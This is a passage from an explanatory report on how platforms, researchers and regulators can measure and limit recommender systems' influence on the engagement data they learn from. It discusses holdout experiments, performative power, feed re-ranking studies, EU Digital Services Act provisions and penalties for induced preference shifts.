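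In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024) surveyed 53,166 Facebook users in 13 countries, drawn from one group that saw ads and another that did not. Those who saw ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook. The researchers also offered people money to give up the site for a month, and some of the offers were real. The median amount people required was $31.04 with ads and $31.95 without, but the difference was not statistically significant. The study would probably have detected a gap of more than $3.18.

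Ads lead people off the site when they click, so the lower usage does not show that ads had changed anyone. Facebook could separate the two effects as Google does, by showing ads for a day to a random part of the holdout group and comparing that part with people who had seen ads for years. The survey also covered only people active in the past month, so it would miss anyone whom ads had driven away. Both groups have a ranked feed, so the holdout measures the effect of ads but not of the recommender.

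Other holdouts do concern ranking. Sigerson and colleagues describe one in which Facebook removed some of the ranking rules that penalise low-quality posts, such as clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month this group was more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years it was less active than everyone else. YouTube saw a similar reversal when it lowered the scores of "trashy" videos. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but higher than in the holdout group after three months.

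The experts at the workshop regarded such reversals as rare. In 200 Netflix tests, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of cases. This supports using short tests to choose between versions, but it is weaker evidence that they can detect capture. Two months may be too short, and the exceptions tend to involve content quality, where short-term engagement is most misleading. An effect can also grow considerably without changing sign. The experts said that on social media, a ranking change may take about a month to reach half its eventual effect on daily users. If half the remaining effect then appears each month, a two-week test shows less than a third of the eventual effect.

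Long tests are also an unrepresentative sample, because companies tend to stop tests with very large effects early and reserve formal holdouts for their most important changes. A holdout can also become harder to interpret over time, because the company keeps updating the product outside it. After two years, the gap between the two reflects many changes, including those that the algorithms made by learning from new data. Sigerson and colleagues list separating these effects as an open problem.

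### Testing for performativity directly

A company can disturb individual predictions instead of comparing whole systems. In *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013) add a small random number to each prediction before the system uses it, then check whether the model's next predictions are related to those numbers. Because the numbers are random, they can affect later predictions only through the outside world. They tested the method on a model in a working search engine.

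Randomly changing predictions would distinguish the fixed and responsive worlds, whose logs are identical. Suppose the company raises its prediction by 0.01 for a random half of its videos and lowers it by 0.01 for the rest. After retraining in the responsive world, predictions for the raised videos are 0.016 higher than for the lowered ones. Dividing by the original gap of 0.02 gives 0.8, which is *b*, the response to the prediction. At the stable point of this linear loop, *b* is also the self-produced share of engagement. In the fixed world, the same calculation gives zero.

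The estimate is more precise when the noise is larger relative to the natural variation in predictions. If predictions naturally vary with a standard deviation of 0.05 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, the standard error is 5/√*n* for *n* videos, or 0.05 for 10,000 videos. Halving the noise would require four times as many videos for the same precision. Wager and colleagues show that accounting for each video's previous prediction makes the estimate more precise. *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015) notes that more noise makes feedback easier to measure but makes the predictions worse.

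The measured slope applies only to predictions near the current ones and to effects that appear by the next update, so it would leave out a change in taste that takes a year. The noise must also be large enough to change what people see, since users can't respond to it if the feed shows the same videos in the same order.

### How many users does a test need?

A simpler test assigns the predictions at random. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) proposes this for outcomes with two possible values, such as click or no click. Half the cases get one prediction and half get the other. If the two groups' outcomes differ by more than chance would explain, the predictions affect them. A company can run this test while it is still collecting data, before it trains a model.

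Let *p*₀ and *p*₁ be the click rates under the two predictions. For a chi-squared test at the usual 5% significance level, Gower-Winter and Krempl estimate the number of cases needed in each group as:

N = 3.841 × [2(p₀ + p₁) − (p₀ + p₁)²] / [2(p₀ − p₁)²]

Suppose promotion raises the click rate from 0.10 to 0.12. If each user provides one response, the test needs about 1,900 users per group. If promotion raises the rate only to 0.102, the effect is a tenth as large and the test needs about 174,000 users per group.

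These numbers are too low for a reliable test. The formula finds the sample size at which a typical result would fall exactly on the cut-off for significance, 3.841. About half of all results fall below that cut-off by chance, so the test's statistical power, the probability that it detects an effect that exists, is only about 50%. Researchers usually want at least 80%, which takes roughly twice as many users, or about 3,800 per group for the larger effect and 356,000 for the smaller one.

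Gower-Winter and Krempl tried the test on data from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion site that had randomly placed some recommended items on the left, centre or right of the page. Position affected clicks in the men's data but had no detectable effect in the women's. The effect in the men's data was so small that the test detected it in only 52% of random samples of 100,000 records.

A negative result can also be wrong because opposite effects cancel out, which more data won't fix. If promoting a horror trailer makes fans more likely to click and everyone else less likely to, by the same amount, the average click rate does not change. A positive result establishes performativity but is not enough to establish capture.

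### Looking for changes in what arrives

Predictions can also influence which cases a system receives next. If a bank approves a certain kind of loan application, it may receive more of them. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method called CheckerBoard detection for this kind of feedback. The method temporarily replaces the model's predictions with a fixed pattern. It divides the range of one feature, such as loan size, into bands, predicts "yes" in alternate bands and "no" in the others, then swaps them after a set number of arrivals. If the predictions attract similar cases, each band should receive more cases while its prediction is favourable and fewer after the swap. An unrelated trend would be unlikely to follow the swaps.

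In simulations, the method usually found strong feedback and coped well with most unrelated changes. It also raised false alarms in up to 20% of runs without feedback, far more than the 1% expected from its significance threshold. It failed on credit card data in which only 0.172% of cases were in the rarer class. The researchers knew of no real dataset with confirmed feedback of this kind, so they added artificial feedback to existing data.

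The method is also harder to use on a large platform because it needs deliberately wrong predictions and works poorly once the ordinary model has brought arrivals to a steady state. In one comparison, detection fell noticeably when such a model handled just a quarter of the cases. Gower-Winter and colleagues conclude that a company should look for this feedback before the model settles, but a mature platform's model may have settled long ago.

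The idea could still help in studying creators, whom most of the other designs leave out. A video platform could favour short clips in one period and long ones in the next, then check whether creators upload more of whichever length it favours.

### Which routes each design can detect

The five routes from a platform's outputs to its signal are missing data, prominence, changed tastes and habits, departures, and adaptation by creators. Which of these routes an experiment can detect depends on what differs between its groups.

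| Design | Can detect | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary A/B test | Prominence, if the versions rank items differently | Missing data that the versions share or fill in for each other, earlier changes in taste, slow departures, creators |
| Separate training data | Missing data and prominence | Earlier changes in taste, slow departures, and creators unless each creator's items stay with one group |
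| Post-period or daily re-randomisation | Changed tastes and habits, and departures if the count includes everyone assigned | Missing data, prominence, creators |
| Recommender holdout from sign-up | Prominence, changed tastes and departures, all mixed together | Missing data if the groups share training data, and creators |
| Random noise or random predictions | Prominence, and missing data if the changes bring up items that people would not have seen | Slow changes in taste, departures, creators |
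| CheckerBoard detection | Departures if the cases are visits, or creators if they are uploads | Missing data, prominence, changed tastes |

### A protocol for detecting capture

No single design covers every route, so a company would have to combine several. The following protocol combines the designs above and is not an established procedure.

1. Fix the signal, the baseline and the threshold before collecting data. The signal might be the share of accounts that watch something on a given day, the baseline a feed of recent videos in random order, and the threshold a self-produced share of 50%. The choice of signal matters because, at Netflix, the recommender had far more effect on what people watched than on whether they watched.
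2. Perturb exposure. Randomly assign new accounts to the recommender or the baseline when people sign up, so that neither group has a history with the platform. Within the recommender group, add noise to the predictions to estimate how strongly engagement responds to them.
3. Separate the training data. The recommender may learn from other users who have the same recommender, but not from people with the random feed. Their reactions would fill gaps that the recommender normally leaves in its own data.
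4. Measure again after the treatment ends. Give both groups the random feed, which uses no stored profiles, and count everyone who has left as not watching.
5. Compute the self-produced share. Subtract the signal under the baseline from the signal under the recommender, and divide the result by the signal under the recommender.

Suppose that after a year, 40% of accounts in the recommender group watch something on a given day, compared with 24% in the baseline group. The self-produced share is 16/40, or 40%, which is below the threshold. The company then gives everyone the random feed, and the figures settle at 28% and 24%. Four points of the original 16-point gap remain as a lasting difference between the users, and the other 12 depended on the recommender. A different common feed could give a different split, because people's changed tastes may matter more on some feeds than on others.

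The same platform could cross the threshold with a stricter baseline, such as a version with search and no feed. If only 12% of accounts would watch something on that version, the self-produced share would be 28/40, or 70%. A company that chose its baseline after seeing the results could therefore get the answer it preferred.

The smaller the lasting effect, the larger the experiment must be. By the formula above, doubled to give 80% power, the company would need about 130 accounts per group to detect a difference between 40% and 24%, and about 1,900 per group to detect a difference between 28% and 24%. If the lasting difference were only 0.4 points, it would need about 180,000 per group.

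Even a large experiment of this kind would miss the effect on creators, who adapt their work to the main recommender and are seen by both groups. To measure that effect, the company would have to change the feed for whole countries or language communities, so that local creators' audiences used the new system. It would then have only a few dozen units to compare and could detect only large effects.

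## What can outside researchers and regulators measure?

Outside researchers and regulators can alter what volunteers see, run their own accounts, and sometimes obtain a company's records, but they can't assign a platform's new accounts to a holdout or separate its training data. They can therefore measure how much the platform's choices influence its users, but the share of engagement that the platform itself produces is much harder to measure.

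### Performative power

Performative power is how much a firm can change its participants' behaviour or outcomes by changing its algorithm. Hardt and colleagues define it as:

P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) × Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here *U* is the set of participants, such as viewers, and *F* is the set of algorithms the firm could switch to. The term *z*(*u*) is the data on participant *u* today, and *z_f*(*u*) is the data the same person would produce under algorithm *f*. "Dist" measures the gap between the two, and E averages it over random variation. The formula averages this gap over all participants for each algorithm, then takes the largest of those averages ("sup" is, roughly, the maximum).

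Suppose three people watch 10, 20 and 30 minutes of cooking videos a day, and under another feed they would watch 15, 15 and 30. The changes are 5, 5 and 0 minutes, so performative power is at least 3.3 minutes, even though average viewing stays at 20. An experiment that gave each person only one of the feeds would compare group averages and could miss this effect. For this reason, and because an investigator cannot try every possible algorithm, experiments give a lower bound on performative power.

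The investigator chooses which participants and data to study. If the participants are creators and the data is the length of their videos, the same formula measures a platform's power over what people make, which most experiments inside platforms don't measure.

Hardt and colleagues also prove that a firm with little performative power gains little from steering. If no available algorithm would change the data much, a model trained in the ordinary way on existing data performs nearly as well as any other the firm could use.

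### Alternatives and market share

Good alternatives reduce performative power because they limit what people will put up with. Suppose a recommendation is worth £50 a week to a video maker who could earn £30 on another site. The maker will spend up to £20 a week adapting videos to the algorithm. If the other site paid £45, the limit would be £5, and at £50 the maker would not adapt at all. In Hardt and colleagues' model, performative power is at most proportional to this difference in value between the platform and the alternative.

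In a model where two firms offer perfect substitutes to people who always pick the better one, neither firm has any performative power in equilibrium. This result depends on people comparing the two, which someone watching a feed that plays the next video automatically may seldom do. Personalisation increases a firm's performative power, because a single rule for everyone mainly moves people close to its cut-off, while a separate rule for each person can move each person as far as that person will go.

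Market share, which counts who uses a service, can be a poor guide to this kind of power. Accounts are usually free and easy to open, so many people have several, and some are barely active. A regulator must also decide which companies belong in the market. If it overlooks a competitor, it will overestimate the firm's share. A measurement of performative power would still reflect that competitor, because users who have an alternative respond less to what the firm does.

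High performative power does not establish harm, since a feed that could double the time people spend learning a language would also have it. It does not establish capture either, because it measures what the firm could do, and the firm may not be doing it.

### Measuring it on a search engine

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured performative power on Google and Bing without either company's help. Eighty-five volunteers installed a Chrome extension that could rearrange a page of search results before it appeared. For each Google search, the extension picked at random from the original page and six altered versions. Three swapped two of the top three results, one hid shopping boxes, one hid both shopping boxes and ads, and one combined hiding with a swap. The process took about 40 milliseconds, too short for people to notice. The extension recorded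 the position of each click but not the search itself.

The volunteers made 56,971 clicks between September 2023 and January 2024. The researchers could use 45,625 of these, nearly 99% of which were on Google. The top ordinary result received 43% of clicks in its usual place and 24% when the extension moved it down one place, a relative drop of 44%.

| Change to the Google results page | Clicks lost by the affected result |
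|---|---|
| First result moved to second place | 44% |
| First result moved to third place | 63% |
| Second result moved to third place | 39% |
| Shopping box added above or beside the first result | 23% |
| Ads and shopping box added | 44% |
| Shopping box added and first result moved down one place | 53% |
| Ads and shopping box added and first result moved down one place | 66% |

The last four rows cover only searches for which Google had shown a shopping box, about 3% of the total. The researchers worked out the effect of adding boxes and ads by hiding existing ones.

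The 44% in the first row is a self-produced share for one result, with second place as the baseline. On average, whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks, so a search engine trained on those clicks could have had its ranking confirmed under any of the orders tested. Relevance still mattered, since Google's original top result got more clicks in first place than the other results did when moved there.

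The researchers recruited the volunteers by contacting them personally, so the exact figures may not hold for everyone. The Bing results come from only about 600 searches. The analysis also assumes that one altered page does not affect how a person searches later, so by design the experiment measures immediate behaviour, not lasting change.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues designed the test with the European Commission's case against Google in mind. In 2017 the Commission fined Google's parent company, Alphabet, €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping comparison service in search results, and the EU's highest court upheld the ruling in 2024. To show how a regulator might use such measurements, the researchers suppose that 80% of visits to a rival site come through Google, and that 70% of those arrive when the site is among the top two results. If demoting the site and adding boxes to the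 results page removes 53% of those clicks, Google can redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30%, of the site's traffic. If only 20% of visits came through Google, the figure would be about 7%, because most visitors would reach the site in other ways.

### Accounts that imitate real viewers

An automated account that only follows recommendations can't show whether a person with the same history would have watched something milder or more extreme without the recommendations. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) added that comparison.

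Researchers took 125 viewing histories from a panel of desktop users, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right channels. For each history, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same evidence about all of them. One account then watched the next 60 videos the real person had watched. The other three followed recommendations. One always took the top video in the sidebar, one picked at random from the sidebar, and one picked at random from the homepage.

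On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the account that copied the person. The gap was small for people with centrist histories and largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that viewers' own preferences mostly determine what they watch, and that recommendations, if anything, have a moderating influence.

A second experiment tested how quickly YouTube's recommendations adjust when someone's viewing changes. Accounts with a far-right history switched to watching videos from a moderate viewer's history. Within about 30 videos, the sidebar recommendations matched those for a moderate viewer, whether the far-right history was 30 or 120 videos long. The homepage adjusted more slowly, especially after the longer history, and still offered a few far-right videos after 90 moderate ones.

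This method measures exposure, meaning what the system offers an account with a given history. Its results are good evidence against the claim that YouTube's recommendations in early 2023 pushed such viewers towards more partisan videos than they would have watched anyway. But the method, like the Netflix study's, treats tastes as the viewers' own even though earlier recommendations may have helped form them. Automated accounts have no tastes to change, so the method can't detect whether recommendations change tastes. The researchers compressed months of viewing into two or three days and scored videos by the politics of their channel, and neither step measures how engagement would have differed.

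### Re-ranking a live feed

Researchers can use a browser extension to experiment on a social feed, much as the search experiment did on a results page. In Piccardi and colleagues' study of X, the extension intercepted the posts X had chosen for a person, sent them to a language model for scoring, and reordered them before they appeared. The model checked political posts for eight signs of hostility to democracy or to the other party, such as support for political violence, and flagged a post if it had at least four.

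The experiment ran in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 people completed it. Each took part for ten days, with their feed unchanged for the first three. In one group, flagged posts were moved far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91% compared with a control group. In another, extra flagged posts were inserted, which raised exposure by 23%. Afterwards, on a scale from 0 to 100, the first group felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than its control group did, and the second felt 2.5 degrees colder. Surveys within the feed also found changes of about five points in anger, but the survey after the experiment found no significant effect on emotions.

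The evidence on engagement is mixed. The 2024 draft of the study reports no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. People with less hostile feeds liked 4.2% of posts, compared with 5.0% in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. The Decoder's article on the study, however, reports that these people spent less time on X and gave fewer likes. There may therefore be an effect on engagement that is too small for an experiment of this size to measure well.

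By re-ranking a feed, researchers can measure exposure and behaviour directly, and they can use surveys to measure attitudes. The final survey took place a day after the experiment ended, so it can't establish that the change in warmth lasted. An extension also has access only to the posts the platform sends. Piccardi and colleagues had no access to the full stock of posts, so they had to take the hostile posts they inserted from other participants' feeds. They compared X's usual feed with the same feed after moving one kind of post, and neither is close to a feed without a recommender.

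### Switching people between feeds

X already let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, so Gauthier and colleagues could run their experiment there without software to change anyone's feed. About 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. Among those who let an extension check, 89% were on their assigned feed.

The extension also recorded the first 100 posts that people would see on each feed. Posts averaged 13,212 likes on the algorithmic feed and 2,781 on the chronological one. Among people who began on the chronological feed, 82% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed said they used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed.

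This is the only one of the four studies with good evidence of a change that could outlast the treatment, because it found that the algorithm had altered whom people followed. The researchers obtained the follows from public account data, but they had to rely on people's own reports of how much they used X. They did not return everyone to the same feed and measure use again, so they can't tell whether the algorithm had changed people's habits. A chronological feed is also a weak baseline for measuring capture if it still carries the effects of earlier recommendations.

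### Two halves of the loop

None of these studies gives the self-produced share of the signal. Calculating it requires a baseline feed, new accounts and separate training data, as in the protocol for companies. Researchers can't reproduce that with a thousand volunteers on a platform with hundreds of millions of users, because the shared models are trained almost entirely on other users' data.

Automated accounts measure one half of the loop, how recommendations respond to viewing, and extensions measure the other half, how people respond to recommendations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 10-point rise in cooking's share of someone's feed raises cooking's share of their viewing by 6 points, and that a 10-point rise in its share of viewing raises its share of the feed by 7 points. Each trip round the loop then returns 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%, of any change. An outside event that would permanently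 raise cooking's share of viewing by 10 points without the loop would raise it by about 17 points with the loop, which would account for 42% of that rise.

Such an estimate would need both measurements from the same platform, for the same kind of content and similar users, so the YouTube and X studies can't be combined to produce it. It would also assume that responses stay proportional as they grow, and it would leave out creators and slow changes in taste. But it wouldn't require the company's cooperation, and it would come closer to measuring capture than either measurement alone.

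### What European law opens up

The EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, places its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires these companies to assess at least once a year whether their services create systemic risks, including risks to mental health and to children, and how their recommenders contribute. Article 37 requires them to pay for a yearly independent audit. The companies publish reports on the assessments and audits but may remove confidential information.

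A platform could satisfy these duties without learning whether it is captured. Auditors check compliance with the Act, which does not require a company to estimate how much of its engagement it produces itself. Risk assessments concern harm, but a feed can be captured simply because the platform never collects reactions to most of what it could show.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets regulators demand the data they need to check compliance, along with explanations of how a recommender works and how the company tests it. Independent researchers studying systemic risks can apply to a national regulator for access to internal data. Detailed rules for these applications took effect on 29 October 2025, with a preamble that gives examples of what researchers might request, including records of what individuals saw and did, data used to personalise recommendations, and the results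 of A/B tests. A company can ask the regulator to amend a request if it does not have the data or if disclosure would seriously endanger security or trade secrets.

Article 38 could also help with experiments, because it requires these platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling the user. Researchers could pay people in Europe to switch between versions, as Gauthier and colleagues did on X, without waiting for a company to offer the choice voluntarily.

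The European Commission has also used the Act against addictive design. In April 2024 it opened proceedings over TikTok Lite, an app whose users earned points towards rewards by doing tasks such as watching videos. TikTok agreed to withdraw the rewards programme from the EU, and the Commission made that promise legally binding in August 2024. In February 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary finding that the design of TikTok's main app breached the Act. It cited endless scrolling, automatic play, notifications and the highly personalised recommender. A preliminary finding does not settle the case, and the company can respond to it.

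Addictive design and capture overlap, but showing each one requires different evidence. Someone may scroll for hours through videos that suit tastes they formed elsewhere, which could harm them even if the recommender never changed those tastes. To show that the recommender had changed users' tastes, the Commission would need to compare those users with similar people who had used a different feed.

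### What a regulator would have to request

The most useful records may come from platforms that already add randomness to their recommendations, as Netflix does. A regulator would need the items shown, the candidates left out, the model's predictions, the probability of showing each item, and what the user did next. An analyst needs the probabilities to separate random differences in exposure from those that reflected the system's predictions about the user. The analyst can then estimate how strongly engagement responds to promotion across the whole platform, a scale no group of volunteers could match.

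Holdout results would show effects that build up over longer periods. A regulator should ask for all of them, including those from holdouts that a company stopped early, because a selection could favour the company's case. It would also need to know when people entered each group, what feed they saw, whether the groups shared training data, and how the company counted people who left. It would need the totals as well as the differences between groups, because the self-produced share is the difference divided by the total.

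A model's retraining schedule determines how much of the loop an experiment has time to capture. In the earlier example of a loop that settles at 80% self-produced engagement, two retrainings close only 36% of the gap between the first prediction and the final one. A two-week test would include many retrainings of a model that updates daily but perhaps none of one that updates monthly. The regulator would therefore need the date of each update and the period and users covered by its training data.

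Some of the necessary evidence may not exist. If a company has never kept new accounts on a random feed, regulators and researchers cannot get the comparison by requesting records. Article 40 gives access to data but does not require anyone to run an experiment. A company under investigation could offer to run one as part of a binding commitment, but it would have to choose the baseline carefully. According to Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, a Bing experiment in the Google Shopping investigation had to stop after a week because the altered results were noticeably worse for users.

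## How can a platform keep its signal tied to something it did not cause?

To tie its signal to something it did not cause, a platform needs an idea of what its users would be like without it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) defines influence as any difference between how a person's preferences develop with a system and how they would have developed if the system had done nothing. A feed always has to show something, so it is hard to say what "doing nothing" means for it. The company must therefore decide which version of the user counts as uninfluenced.

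### Which user is the standard?

Carroll and colleagues imagine a system that can turn a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The first conspiracy video loses 100 points by his original standards, but each later one gains 100 by his new standards. If the company scores each video by Bob's preferences at the time, converting him produces a net gain from the third video onwards.

The company could instead score everything by the preferences Bob had when he joined. This works only if it records them before the feed changes them. If it first measures them after his conversion, the same rule rewards keeping him converted. Asking him again later does not help, because he now wants the videos. An early standard also does not always prevent change. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the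 life. A system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was unhappy.

A second standard is what the same person would be like after a period on a random or chronological feed, which accounts for changes that would have happened anyway. Measuring this requires a company to keep a holdout group on such a feed, and those users engage less. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects figures from several platforms. In a 2018 Facebook test of a mostly chronological feed, time spent was down 3% after ten days and still falling. In a 2020 test, it was down by an average of 20% over three months on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. People whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day. A chronological feed is not neutral either,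 because earlier ranked feeds may have influenced whom people follow.

The third standard is what the person would want on reflection. This is attractive, but somebody has to decide which of the person's judgements is the considered one. Suppose Alice asks an AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and months later asks it to ignore that instruction and order a burger. Either request could be the considered one.

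Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including versions of all three standards, and find a serious fault in each. Some reward unwanted influence, while others are so cautious that the best action is often to do nothing. Better data would not fix these faults, because the analysis already assumes full knowledge of how each person's preferences would change.

### Penalising departures from a safe baseline

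An earlier paper with the same first author, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, does not fully commit to either of the first two standards. Its ideal reference is a person who could see all available content and choose freely from it. Since no company can observe such a person, the researchers substitute someone who gets random recommendations.

They train a model on logs of what people saw and chose, infer how tastes move, and simulate the same users under a new recommender before anyone deploys it. Each item the user picks then gets three ratings, which the researchers add with equal weights:

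Score = r(tastes now) + r(tastes at the start) + r(tastes under a random feed)

An item that appeals only to the person the feed has created does well on the first rating and badly on the other two.

The researchers tested this on simulated users who began with similar tastes. They compared a recommender that considers only the next choice with one that uses reinforcement learning over a longer horizon.

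| Recommender | Rated by tastes now | Rated by tastes at the start | Rated by tastes under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, engagement only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning, engagement only | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Reinforcement learning, with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, reinforcement learning got the most engagement by showing items that the original users would have found worthless on average. The penalty reduced that engagement by about 30%. The high ratings in the last two columns for the system trained with the penalty are less surprising, because the researchers trained it to raise them.

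In practice, a company would have to train and evaluate such a system on a model of its users. When the researchers also tried this, the penalty reduced engagement by about 14%. The learned model ranked the two recommenders correctly, and its estimate for the penalised one was nearly right. But it gave the unpenalised one, the one that most needed flagging, a total score of 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. The researchers had also designed the simulation so that changing people's tastes would increase engagement, so the loss on real platforms might be larger or smaller.

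The penalty counters active capture, in which the learner gains by changing people. It can also prevent some later passive capture, because users whose tastes have changed less produce less distorted data. But the user model learns from the platform's own logs, so if earlier recommenders shaped the people in those logs, their "tastes at the start" include that influence.

### When the baseline is an influence, and influence is welcome

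A random feed also affects people. In the model by Lankireddy and colleagues, it moves everyone's tastes towards the average of the catalogue, and that catalogue may consist of videos that creators made to suit the usual recommender. Penalising departures from a random feed can therefore pull people towards whatever is plentiful. The comparison is still informative, but calling its result "natural", as the 2022 paper does, overstates it.

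Some departures from a baseline are also good for the user. Suppose a listener hears free jazz as noise, and a music service introduces it gradually until it is their favourite music a year later. Judged by their original tastes, the service spent months playing them bad music. On a random feed, they might never have heard enough jazz to learn to like it. The change would count as a harm under either baseline, although the listener may consider it the best thing the service ever did for them.

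Carroll and colleagues accept that people use some systems, such as tutors and therapy chatbots, because they want to change. They propose allowing influence only when every version of the person that could result would rate the outcome at least as highly as having no system. That would protect Bob but probably rule out the jazz, because today's listener dislikes it. In several of their examples, doing nothing is the only policy that meets this condition.

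Their framework leaves out how people want to change. Someone can dislike jazz and still want to learn to like it. A music service could offer an introduction to jazz that listeners choose to start and can stop at any time. This would give them a say in how the service changes them, although the service would still influence their later enjoyment.

### Fresh data from exploration

Missing data is easier to deal with, because the company can show people things that its model would have left out. It might set aside 1% of recommendations for random items. The model's predictions cannot affect which of these items people see, so people's reactions to them fill gaps that the usual ranking would leave. In the Netflix study, the estimated loss from fully random recommendations was 16% of engagement. If the loss were proportional, randomising 1% of recommendations would reduce engagement by about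 0.16%. Choosing at random from items the person might like would reduce engagement less, but the company would learn nothing about the items it excluded.

The sleep campaign that Luo and colleagues studied suggests that a little new exposure can have large effects. It changed at most about one in 400 of each person's daily recommendations, but total time in the app rose by 2.18% during the campaign and stayed about 0.8% to 1% higher for the next six weeks. The researchers call this "forced exploration" because, in their account, the campaign gave the system data on celebrity clips that its usual ranking had not collected.

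If that explanation is right, the system should have learned little from the campaign about people who already saw many celebrity videos or had no interest in them, and most about those in between. Luo and colleagues divided users into five groups by how much celebrity content the feed had recommended to them the week before. During the campaign, celebrity content's share of recommendations rose by 1.1% in the second-highest group and 1.7% in the third-highest, and barely changed in the highest. The pattern fits the explanation, but none of the differences between groups was statistically significant.

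Staff also chose one kind of video to promote, so the campaign was not random exploration. People who came to watch more celebrity content may have liked it all along or acquired the taste from the feed. Even if the system's picture of its users became more accurate, the result was more use of the app in the middle of the night.

Exploration addresses passive capture that comes from missing data. If the company also varies where it places the random items, it can measure the effect of prominence. Exploration does not undo changes in taste, because earlier feeds have already shaped the people reacting to the random items.

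### Weighting the logs

A company can also correct its ordinary logs if it recorded how likely the feed was to show each item. Propensity weighting divides every logged click by that probability. A click on something the feed had a 10% chance of showing counts as ten clicks, to stand in for the people who might have clicked but never saw it:

Estimated click rate = (1/n) × Σ (click / probability of display)

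Here *n* is the total number of visits, including those on which the feed did not show the item.

In an invented example, a feed shows either a cooking video or a football video on each visit. It receives 500 visits from cooking fans and 500 from other people. It shows the cooking video on 90% of the fans' visits and 10% of the other visits, and the football video on the rest.

| | Shown to fans | Clicks by fans | Shown to others | Clicks by others | Click rate in the logs | Weighted click rate |
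|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking video | 450 | 135 | 50 | 5 | 28% | 20% |
| Football video | 50 | 10 | 450 | 117 | 25.4% | 23% |

The cooking video looks more popular in the raw logs because the feed showed it mainly to people who were likely to click on it. For the weighted rate, the 135 clicks count as 135/0.9, or 150, and the other five count as 5/0.1, or 50, for a total of 200 clicks from 1,000 visits. If the company had to show everyone the same video, the football video would do better.

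But a few rare events can dominate the weighted estimate. With these numbers, the standard error of the cooking video's weighted rate is about 2.5 percentage points, nearly as large as the gap between the videos. If the feed showed the cooking video to only 1% of the other people, one click from them would raise the estimate by ten points. Analysts often cap the weights to reduce this noise, but capping brings back some of the original bias. If the feed never showed the video to those people, there are no reactions to weight, so the method depends on exploration, which reduces engagement.

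Like exploration, weighting addresses missing data. It can correct for prominence if the company records the probability of showing each item in each position. Weighting estimates how today's users would react, so the result still reflects changes in their tastes and can't recover the reactions of people who have left.

### When behaviour misleads without any loop

Better estimates of what people will do may still be a poor guide to what they want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps. The host may conclude that the guest wants more, when the guest is hoping someone will take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

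In their model, an impulsive "system 1" and a forward-looking "system 2" share control of each user. After each item, there is a probability *q* that system 2 still has something to gain from continuing, and a probability *p* that the item hooks system 1, in which case the user goes on to the next one regardless of system 2. On average, a session contains 1/(1 − *q*) items that the user values and *p*/(1 − *p*) that they watch only because they were hooked.

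Suppose *q* is 0.8 and *p* is 0.5. The average session then has five worthwhile videos and one wasted one. If a worthwhile video is worth 1.5 and the time spent on any video could have been worth 1 elsewhere, the user gains 5 × 0.5 − 1, or 1.5. A company could lengthen the session to seven videos by making the feed more rewarding, which adds a worthwhile video and raises the gain to 2, or by making it more compulsive, which adds a wasted one and lowers the gain to 0.5. A test that measured session length would give the same result for both changes.

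If the company kept making the feed more compulsive, sessions would lengthen until they averaged seven and a half videos. Beyond that point the user would expect opening the app to leave them worse off, and would quit. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

As with the car-crash footage, none of this is capture, because the user arrives with the same inner conflict every time. That conflict is a reason to ask people what they want as well as observe what they do.

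### Asking people what they want

Several platforms ask a small random sample of users about a post, such as whether it was worth their time, and train a model to predict how everyone else would answer. Cunningham and colleagues describe a workshop where five of the seven platforms present were already using such surveys. One reported that its predictions typically correlated at about 0.2 with people's real answers. That accounts for only about 4% of the variation, so most of what people say they want is still missing from the ranking.

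*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* tested what might happen if a feed could use people's stated preferences. In February 2023, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten newest from accounts they followed. Users said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one. They rated the algorithm's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations above the chronological ones, and rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations below the chronological political tweets.

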